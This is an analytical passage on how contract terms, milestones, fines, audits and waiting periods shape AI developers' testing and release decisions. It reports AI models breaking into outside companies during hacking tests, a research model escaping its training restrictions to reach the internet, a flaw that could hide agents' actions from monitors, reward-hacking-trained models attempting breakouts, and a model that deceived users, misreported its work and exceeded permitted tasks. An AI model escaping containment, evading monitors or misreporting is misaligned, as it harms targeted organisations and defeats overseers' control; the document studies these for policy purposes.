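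OpenAI's business terms in 2025 allowed it to suspend access to prevent a "credible risk of harm" to itself, its services or any third party. Anthropic's standard terms excluded liability for a customer's losses from a permitted suspension.

Anthropic would therefore lose $233,000 in sales for the week from a customer that spent the same $1 million a month, and it would owe no credit. If usage made up 79% of sales in the third quarter, as it did over the nine months, a week without any usage-based sales across the whole company would have cost about $1 billion. For a company paid by usage, lost sales are a heavier penalty for an interruption than most service credits could be.

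As with the nuclear reactors, this encourages the provider to prevent breakdowns, but also to keep a questionable system running. It also affects which customers the provider turns away. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, Mint reports. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Many of these customers may be rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers, which is more a commercial problem than a danger to the public. While other customers are waiting for capacity, Anthropic can cut off the violators and sell their share to someone else, but it would lose that revenue if the machines sat idle.

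Liability caps affect the decision to test. If a faulty model caused a $500 million loss to a customer that paid $12 million a year, a cap of 12 months' fees would limit the customer's claim to 2.4% of its loss. The cap does not bind people outside the contract, who could still sue if they could show that the model had caused their injury. But the customer, which knows the most about how the system failed, would gain little money by proving it.

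### Payments that wait for driverless cars

Two contracts in the car industry tied payments to putting an AI system on the road. In May 2018, SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. It would pay $900 million at the start and $1.35 billion when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial deployment.

The $1.35 billion was a milestone payment with no public expiry date, so a delay postponed the money without cancelling it. At an interest rate of 10%, each day of delay would cost about $370,000. Cruise had planned to launch a taxi service in 2019, but that July it postponed the launch and said it needed more testing. Its decision to delay despite the payment is slight evidence that incentives this large don't always outweigh the case for more testing, although the cars may not have worked well enough to launch.

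SoftBank never made its second payment, which was to be $1.35 billion. General Motors bought SoftBank's stake in March 2022, after Cruise had begun offering driverless rides to the public in San Francisco, and invested the $1.35 billion itself. In October 2023, a Cruise car in the city dragged a pedestrian who had been struck by another car. The milestone for SoftBank's payment had been gone for about 18 months by then, so it would be a mistake to attribute the accident to a race for that money.

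In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for Elon Musk that is still in effect. It has 12 blocks of shares, and Musk earns each one only if Tesla reaches both a market value target and an operating target. Two of the operating targets concern self-driving. One is 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation, and the other is 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, driver-assistance software that still required human supervision at the time of the vote. Tesla has to meet each of these two targets on average over three months.

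The targets count cars and subscriptions, not crashes. But a serious crash could lead a regulator to take the fleet off the road, which would lower the three-month average. The award gives Musk a reason to avoid accidents serious enough to stop the service. It does less to discourage minor crashes, or faults that would take years to trace to the software. Because the deadline is ten years away, a month of extra testing in 2027 would barely affect his chance of reaching a target in 2035. But if Tesla were just short of a target near the deadline, a month of extra testing could cost him a fortune.

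This award goes to the person with the most power over the launch, whereas Network Rail's delay payments hardly affected the pay of most of its staff. The award has no obvious equivalent at the AI laboratories, where the known milestones concern computing capacity. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in blocks of $5 billion. Mint reports that the money depends on Anthropic meeting targets for computing capacity, but *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that draws on Amazon's quarterly report, says the targets are for Amazon's deliveries. Either way, the loan rewards building data centres, and a late model would not obviously delay the money.

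### What remains confidential

In its filings, Anthropic discloses more about its computing contracts than any other leading AI laboratory, but it still leaves out most of what an investigator would want. National Law Review found that the table of its contractual obligations stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the first public version. Anthropic did not name the five customers that provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has a contract with a delivery date and a delay penalty. The company also does not disclose how it decides the split of computing between training, research and customers. According to Wang and Soni, the September draft did not state how much it spends on safety research, although Anthropic had separately said that safety work took about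 6% of its research computing in one sample week in July.

OpenAI has filed its own prospectus confidentially, so the public can't yet compare the two companies' obligations. Standard terms of service also don't show who pays for the credits a cloud company owes its customers because a developer has withdrawn a model.

Share prospectuses are also a poor place to look for the clauses that matter most to safety. Securities law requires companies to disclose what is important to investors, which usually means large sums. A rebate as large as the one Boeing offered Southwest over training, nearly $400 million, would be less than 0.05% of Anthropic's commitments, so the company might not have to disclose it.

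## How AI developers have chosen between testing and release

AI developers have sometimes cut safety testing short to launch a product, and in 2026 several of them postponed training or releases to do more safety work. Nobody has publicly traced any of these decisions to a term in a contract. Comparing them still gives some idea of how strong the other pressures on a developer are, and whether a company will stop when stopping is expensive.

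Most accounts of rushed testing come from employees and testers who objected to it, while most accounts of delayed releases come from the companies, which benefit from looking careful. The public may therefore hear about the worst cases of haste and the best cases of caution, but very little about ordinary releases.

### From months of testing to days

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which opened the next day. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. If these reports are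 right, the deadline shortened the testing. But OpenAI set the deadline itself, and competition with Google is enough to explain the date without any contractual penalty.

In April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported testers' fears that OpenAI was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. The article relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said that evaluators had recently had only days to do their work and that the tests had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as its models helping to create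 biological weapons.

OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

This defence is reasonable up to a point. GPT-4's testers had to invent many of their tests, which later teams could reuse. Computers can also run tests in a night that would take people months. If a fault appears on average once in 10,000 tasks, running 50,000 tasks has a 99% chance of exposing it, however quickly the tasks run. OpenAI has since used automation to find new weaknesses as well as to repeat old tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), intensive automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6 found "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards for many different requests.

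Automation helps less when testers don't yet know what to look for. One person who tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. More computers would not necessarily have helped them find those capabilities in a week.

People also have to review the test results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how this review fell short for the company's reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards during training. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Faster automated testing had moved the bottleneck to human reviewers, who had to rule on each environment that an automated system flagged as suspicious. They dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms.

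The *Financial Times* account is therefore good evidence that OpenAI gave its testers less time, and weaker evidence that they missed dangerous faults as a result. It also points to competition as the reason. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) mentions a former OpenAI researcher's warning about arms-race dynamics. OpenAI had signed voluntary commitments, but no binding law in Britain or the United States required a minimum period of testing, so it could shorten the tests without anyone's permission.

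### When Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself about developing dangerous models. Until February 2026, the policy included a promise not to train such models unless the company could guarantee in advance that its safety measures would be adequate. According to Security Careers Help, a website that summarised a report in *TIME*, the new version dropped that guarantee, and Anthropic instead promised to be more open about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only if it considered itself the leader in AI and believed that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

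The company cited competition as its reason, arguing that it could not make such promises alone while its rivals kept developing AI. If the more careful developers paused, it said, the less careful ones would set the pace of development. Some of the economic models discussed earlier support this argument, since in them one firm's restraint achieves little unless its rivals match it.

Anthropic's old promise was a safety gate, at least on paper, because it applied however close the competition was. The new one lapses when a rival is level or ahead, which is when the pressure to hurry is likely to be greatest. If Anthropic thought its next model carried a serious risk of catastrophe and OpenAI was a month ahead, the new policy would let it choose whether to stop, whereas the old one would have required it to.

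This could also matter in contract negotiations. A customer or investor who wants an early launch has less reason to press a company that has publicly ruled one out. Once the company says its decision depends on its rivals, the customer can cite those rivals as a reason to launch early.

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for security, safeguards, alignment and government policy. It hopes that making the goals public will help its departments work together on projects that need all of them. Missing a goal would be embarrassing, but it wouldn't necessarily delay a launch.

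The policy changed in the same month as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but the company did not blame a contract for the change.

### Testing that caused harm

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by other developers. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta said on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company after a mistake in setting up a test gave it internet access. In September, Google admitted that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test in May.

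Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. These tests were safety evaluations or closely related to them, so for a few weeks testing less was the more careful choice. Anyone who judged the company's safety effort by its hours of testing would have wrongly concluded that the effort had declined.

The table lists the main stoppages at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

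| Developer and date | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | changes to its training environments | about a month | faulty environments were getting past its checks |
| OpenAI, summer | some training of its most advanced models | two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | the Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic, August | higher-risk training of unreleased models | several weeks | break-ins by Claude |
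| OpenAI, September | training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | an agent got online during training |
| OpenAI, September | release of GPT-6.1 Astra | never released | poor results in safety tests |
| Anthropic, November | first stage of training its next model | at least six weeks | a higher standard of safety |

The April stoppage was the least public and in some ways the most disruptive. Besides freezing its training environments, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

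To find out what such faults could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could have rewarded it. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The company concluded that its checks may have prevented worse incidents, and that gaps in them may have contributed to the ones that happened. This is more evidence linking skipped checks to harm than most of the accident reports could offer, although Anthropic tested its own models and the attacks were simulated.

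### OpenAI's delay to Astra

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next model, might be "Critical" in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model, both during development and before release. The framework therefore worked as a safety check, although OpenAI itself decides whether a model passes.

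By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough. In tests with prompts designed to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also used separate software to detect misuse.

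Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but at first let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities. A developer with a launch date in its contract could also postpone the riskiest part of its product and launch the rest, provided the contract didn't promise the postponed part.

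Further testing left it unclear how safe Astra was. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in its simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two tests used different scenarios, so both results could be correct, and the difference between them is a reason not to rely on the developer's tests alone.

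### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be working offline bypassed the restrictions on its training environment and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes. Stopping the training run took about two and a half hours, Mint reports. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models and stopped their use of tools.

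During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

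The evidence about what was missed under the earlier schedule is unusually good in this case. The flaws already existed while OpenAI was training its models, and a few days of determined testing uncovered them. This doesn't prove that a deadline kept anyone from finding them sooner, since the company may not have thought to look this way.

It is also hard to judge whether 11 days were enough. In October, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, said a review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

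### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking with the user. The model that had got online on 20 September was a different one.

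Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping the model from giving up on difficult tasks and preventing unauthorised behaviour. The company had made the model more persistent, which also made it less obedient. A customer who paid only for completed tasks would have rewarded the persistence.

The decision came at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that AI executives were also due to meet President Trump that day, while their industry faced new pressure to answer for the misuse of its models.

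OpenAI accepted a delay by scrapping GPT-6.1, but it was still competing hard. It released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. GPT-6.1 had been planned for October, so the delay was between two and seven weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI said Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on an AI benchmark for professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

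Developers may keep some later models in-house for longer. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian magazine's summary of a report by Axios, describes debates at OpenAI and Anthropic about never releasing some of their next models. Neither company had decided to withhold a whole generation of models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house does not eliminate the risks. Withholding models would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which happened during testing and training. A developer can still use a withheld model for its own research, so withholding it may cost less than the lost sales.

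### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from a very large amount of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished system) than it had at the time. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

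Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

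Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which carries a CNN report, says the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote that the setbacks had caused "costly delays".

The February policy did not obviously require any of this, because Amodei described a close race rather than a clear lead for Anthropic. The company still paused after dropping its promise to do so, but outsiders now have less basis for predicting when it will pause again.

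Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. It is hard to learn much from the decision without details of what Meta tested or how long it waited.

### What customers lost

The pauses seem to have had little effect on existing customers, because they covered only training, testing and use inside the companies. Customers could keep using the models they already had, though they had to wait longer for a better one. There is no public sign that either developer compensated anyone, and a customer whose service stayed online would have had no service credit to claim.

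The new safeguards affect customers more directly. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. When the monitor flags an action by the model as possibly unauthorised, a person using ChatGPT may have to review it before continuing. If a company has connected its own software to the model, the task stops. A business that runs thousands of such tasks overnight could lose a lot of work while the service stays online, so an ordinary uptime promise would probably not compensate it. A contract that let customers claim for stopped tasks would protect them better, but it would also give the developer a reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

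### Other explanations for the decisions

Competition explains the shortened tests better than it explains the delays. But competitive pressure may have been easier to resist in the second half of 2026, because each developer could see the others stopping too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing this makes restraint easier. That would also give a company a good reason to announce its delays.

Reputation is a more obvious motive, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Three of the six stoppages in the table followed an incident that the company had to explain in public, and a second break-in would have been much more embarrassing than the first. The two stoppages at Anthropic, in April and November, did not follow a public incident.

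Fear of regulation would fit the timing of the GPT-6.1 decision, which came the day before the meeting with Trump. The planned October launch would also explain the timing, since OpenAI could not have waited much longer to decide. Fear of regulation fits Amodei's announcement less well, because in the same essay he called for compulsory testing and for rules to block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. A company that feared regulation would be unlikely to ask for it, unless it expected the rules to slow its rivals more. A company that has already chosen to delay could benefit from a law that makes its rivals delay too.

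Investors could push a developer toward testing or toward release. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, which is weak evidence that shareholders don't punish caution. Part of the news was already public, because Anthropic had told Axios about the pretraining delay by 24 November, and a share price can move on a single day for many other reasons. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2, and had postponed its stock market listing until 2027. Its investors might have wanted a new product, or might have been more worried about another break-in.

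Some of these delays were also ordinary quality control. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a bad product even if it endangers no one else, and it would drive some customers away. The GPT-6.1 decision therefore resembles a reactor owner's decision to fix a fault that would interrupt production. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that pleased its customers but could help someone make a biological weapon.

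The break-ins probably also gave the companies more reason to pay for safety work. An agent that can escape from its test environment can damage the developer's own systems, and its victims are identifiable organisations that can sue. The developer would therefore expect to bear a larger share of the harm than if it were spread across the public.

### What would isolate a contract's effect

Anthropic's November delay comes closest to a test of the effect of contract terms, because the company has published some of its computing commitments. At the rate due in the year to September 2027, these came to about $8.1 billion for the six weeks that it delayed training. Anthropic owed that money whether or not it delayed, and because customers were still short of computing, it could probably rent them some of the capacity it had set aside for pretraining. The delay shows that a large take-or-pay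 commitment does not force a developer to keep to its schedule, at least when the developer has plenty of cash and other uses for the machines.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of a contract term on an AI developer's testing or release decisions. Such a study would be difficult because there are only a few leading developers, each releases a few major models a year, and most of their contracts are secret. The developers have also faced the same competitors and reacted to the same incidents, so two companies with different contracts might behave alike for reasons unrelated to either contract.

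A researcher with access to the contracts could look for the patterns that Carpenter and colleagues found at the FDA. They could first check whether releases cluster just before payment dates, and whether those models later need more safety fixes than others. Clustering alone would not prove much, because a developer may agree to a payment date that matches a launch it had already planned.

A change in a payment date would be better evidence of whether such dates affect testing. Suppose an investor postponed a payment milestone from December to March because of its own financing problems, and the developer then tested its model for three months longer than scheduled. If rivals had not slowed down and the tests had found nothing new, the later payment date would be the most likely explanation for the extra testing. The developer's internal emails might confirm it.

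## Fines, audits and waiting periods as counterweights

Lawmakers and customers can guard against rushed testing without first proving that delay penalties cause it. Fines make skipping a test more expensive, and a compulsory waiting period gives developers time to test without delaying the launch. Auditors can check which tests a developer ran, and contracts can exempt safety work from delay penalties.

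### What a fine has to outweigh

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines apply to providers that refuse to give the Commission access to a model or breach their duties, which for the most capable models include testing. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, caps fines at $1 million per violation.

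A developer that considers only money will compare the cost of delay with the expected fine, which is the amount of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For the hypothetical developer that loses $200,000 a day, a 21-day evaluation costs $4.2 million. If skipping it brings a 10% chance of a $1 million fine in California, the expected fine is $100,000, or half a day's delay. Even if the fine were certain, it would cost only as much as five days' delay. California's fines could exceed the cost of the evaluation only if the developer committed several violations at once.

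If the developer is small enough for the €15 million limit to apply, the EU's maximum fine would outweigh the cost of the evaluation once the chance of paying the fine exceeded 28%. This assumes that a euro is worth a dollar.

For a large developer, 3% of turnover is about 11 days' sales. Suppose a new model would raise sales by a tenth and the developer has idle machines to run it on. A 21-day delay then costs 2.1 days' sales, so the maximum fine is enough to deter the developer if the chance of paying it is above 19%. The developer's size makes no difference, because the fine and the cost of delay both grow with sales. But if the Commission set the fine at a fifth of the maximum, the chance would have to be about 96%.

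The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. If a fifth of the provider's sales came from the EU, losing those sales for 55 days would cost as much as the maximum fine. These powers are too new for anyone to know how AI developers will respond to them, but the polluting plants in Gujarat and America's nuclear reactors both had regulators that could shut them down.

### Fines for missing paperwork

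SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model to the public. The report includes assessments of catastrophic risk, evaluation results and the role of outside evaluators, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*.

Suppose one developer tests for 30 days and another for 3, and both publish accurate reports. Neither owes a fine for a missing report, but if each day of testing costs $200,000, the second saves $5.4 million. The fine gives developers a reason to publish their results, which costs little once the tests are finished, but no reason to find faults.

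The law also penalises certain false statements and failures to follow the developer's own published safety framework. A developer that promised three weeks of testing in its framework could owe a fine for stopping after three days. The risk of a fine makes the promise more credible but also gives the developer a reason to promise less testing.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, says the law is also meant to help lawmakers write better rules. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. Lawmakers can then use what they learn. If a company discloses that it spent only three days on testing, that information is useful to them even if no fine follows. It could also help customers choose between suppliers.

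### Who hires the auditor

Illinois has a framework similar to California's and also requires an annual audit. That audit can come too late to affect a particular launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, so an auditor might first examine a model after its replacement was on sale. The auditor could still discover that tests had become shorter before payment dates, if the law or the developer gave it access to the contracts.

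The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the one-page accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. Under the accord, which Trump called "self-policing", the companies agreed to internal controls, staff to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards.

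On 3 December, the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord has no clear penalty for missing a date. It also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. Four weeks is little time to compare auditors, so some companies may choose a firm that already works for them.

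The bigger weakness is that each company hires its own auditor. Auditors in Gujarat were hired in a similar way, and they reported truthfully much more often once researchers assigned them at random and paid them from a central pool.

Amodei has proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with continuous access much like an employee's. Holland & Knight report that he compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR. Unlike a government supervisor, whom a bank can't dismiss, METR depends on Anthropic's consent and could lose its access even if it takes no fee.

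KTVU reports that Amodei's November essay called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Licensing would let the government exclude dishonest testers, but testers would still have a reason to be lenient if developers could choose among them. The government could instead assign the testers and charge every developer a fee to pay for them. Unlike the FDA's fees, these shouldn't come with deadlines.

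### How a minimum wait changes the calculation

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent about three weeks evaluating it. Other outside evaluators have had less than a week, or no access before release.

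Suppose a law barred developers from releasing a new model until 28 days after training ended. The hypothetical developer would no longer gain $4.2 million by skipping its 21-day evaluation, because it could not launch early. If it found a fault on day 5 and needed another 21 days to fix it and repeat the tests, it would finish on day 26 and still launch on time. If it found the same fault on day 25, it would finish on day 46, and the 18-day delay would cost it $3.6 million. The wait therefore encourages early testing, but the developer may still prefer not to discover a fault near the end of the wait.

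The developer could also spend the 28 days preparing its advertising and run no tests. The wait costs $5.6 million even if the model is harmless or its tests take only a week.

Regulators would have to decide which changes to the model restart the 28-day wait. If every change did, fixing a small safety fault could cost the developer another $5.6 million, so it might leave the fault unfixed. If no change did, the developer could submit an early version and replace it with a more capable one on day 27. A sensible compromise would restart the full wait for a more capable model but require only a short round of repeat tests for a safety fix. Someone independent would have to decide which kind of change it was.

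### Waiting before internal use

A waiting period before public release would still let a developer use an untested model internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that developers should evaluate models earlier, because internal use can be dangerous and thieves could steal a model even if the company has only stored it.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He wants to prevent each new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

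The effect of such a wait grows as AI development speeds up. Suppose developers need each model to build the next. If building a model takes 60 days, a 14-day wait reduces output from about six new models a year to five. If building one takes only 10 days, the same wait reduces output from about 36 to 15. However fast the work becomes, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 models a year and a 90-day wait at most four. In practice the wait would slow development less than this, because researchers could keep using older models.

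During a separate six-week training delay, Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence of what a company can do with extra time, though the count is Anthropic's own and doesn't show how many of the issues were serious. A company forced to wait might not make the same effort.

A rule on internal use would also need an exception for emergencies. If criminals were exploiting a flaw that only the newest model could repair, making defenders wait 60 days would be dangerous. But a developer might describe a rival's launch as an emergency. An outside body could limit this abuse by approving each exception for only one task and a few days, while keeping the waiting period for other work.

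AI Futures Notes warns against delaying a model's public release while its developer uses it internally. Anthropic began using its Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. During such a gap, a company can use a powerful model to build its successor while the public knows little about what the model can do. On this view, a contract that penalizes late release could do some good by shortening the gap. AI Futures Notes acknowledges that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and describes its overall conclusion as far from certain.

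A waiting period before internal use also does not directly change what a developer owes a customer for late delivery. The parties have to amend the contract to do that.

### Three clauses and how a late supplier might abuse them

A contract for an AI system could include the following terms:

- The supplier will not deliver the system, and the customer will not pay for delivery, until a named outside evaluator has had 20 working days to run the listed tests and has confirmed that the system passes.
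- If anyone finds a serious safety fault before delivery, the deadline moves back by the number of days that repair and retesting take, and the supplier owes no delay penalty for those days.
- The supplier may suspend the service if it reasonably believes that running it would endanger anyone, and the suspension does not count as downtime.

The first clause, a safety gate, could make matters worse on its own. The start-up that needs $40 million by 31 December would go bankrupt if the evaluator took until mid-January, so it would press the evaluator to approve the system early. Its contract also needs the second clause, which has to postpone both the delivery date and the date the payment expires.

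The customer and supplier can also agree to drop the gate, however strictly they worded it. They might well do so if both want an early launch and outsiders would suffer most of any harm. An insurer or lender could make this harder by requiring the gate in its own contract with the supplier.

The second clause has a loophole. Suppose the supplier finds a fault that would take 21 days beyond the deadline to fix, and the evaluator has a 50% chance of finding it independently. The supplier gets the extension whoever finds the fault, so it loses nothing by keeping quiet and may even deliver on time. The parties can fix this by extending the deadline only for faults that the supplier reports first. At $200,000 a day, the choice then looks like this:

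| | Supplier reports the fault | Supplier hides the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No extension | $4.2 million | $2.1 million on average |
| Extension for any fault | nothing | nothing |
| Extension only for reported faults | nothing | $2.1 million on average |

A supplier that is late for reasons unrelated to safety could abuse even this version. Suppose it must deliver the system by 1 June but can't finish the ordinary software until 1 July. On 20 May it reports a safety fault, which takes 21 days to fix. If the deadline moves back by 21 days, the supplier pays for 9 days of lateness instead of 30 and saves $4.2 million. The safety work caused none of the delay, since the supplier finished it on 10 June, before the ordinary software was ready.

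The clause should therefore cover only the days that the safety work adds to the schedule, and in this case it adds none. The same problem arises in building contracts when two causes of delay overlap. In *North Midland Building v Cyden Homes* (2018), the English Court of Appeal upheld a term that denied the builder extra time for a delay that overlapped with one it was responsible for. Applying such a term to AI would require the evaluator to see the supplier's whole schedule as well as its test results.

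Extensions also cost the customer money. If there is a one-in-three chance of a fault that adds 21 days, and each day of delay costs the customer $200,000, the customer should want about $1.4 million off the price. It may also want to limit the extension to one round of repairs, so that a careless supplier can't keep delaying without penalty.

The third clause would tempt a provider to report an ordinary outage as a safety suspension. Under terms like Amazon Bedrock's, a customer spending $1 million a month could claim a credit of about $949,000 after a 37-hour outage. If an evaluator caught one false safety claim in four, and a provider that was caught owed only the original credit, lying would save the provider about $711,000 on average. A much larger charge for lying might deter it, but a court could rule that the charge is a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

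Better records would help more, because a genuine suspension begins when someone decides to switch the service off, while a breakdown usually begins with an error or an alarm. The contract could require the provider to name that person and give the reason within an hour, and to keep the system's logs for the evaluator. It could also require a refund for the time offline, so that the provider never earns money from a suspended service. A discount for advance notice, like the one in Schedule 4 on Britain's railways, would suit planned retesting but not a danger discovered the same day.

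No study seems to have compared AI contracts with and without these clauses. A gate can also apply to the wrong company, as United Space Alliance's did on the Space Shuttle. If the gate applies only to a company that adapts another developer's AI, that developer might respond by doing less safety work, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Competing developers could reduce the pressure on each other by agreeing to wait, but American law may forbid it. The Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree to produce less usually raise prices or leave customers with worse products, so courts treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal without weighing its benefits. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits to competition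 against its harms.

Holland & Knight warn that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output, in which case a safety motive would probably not make it legal. A plan to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable would look very different to a court. A federal law on joint research gives such projects only partial protection.

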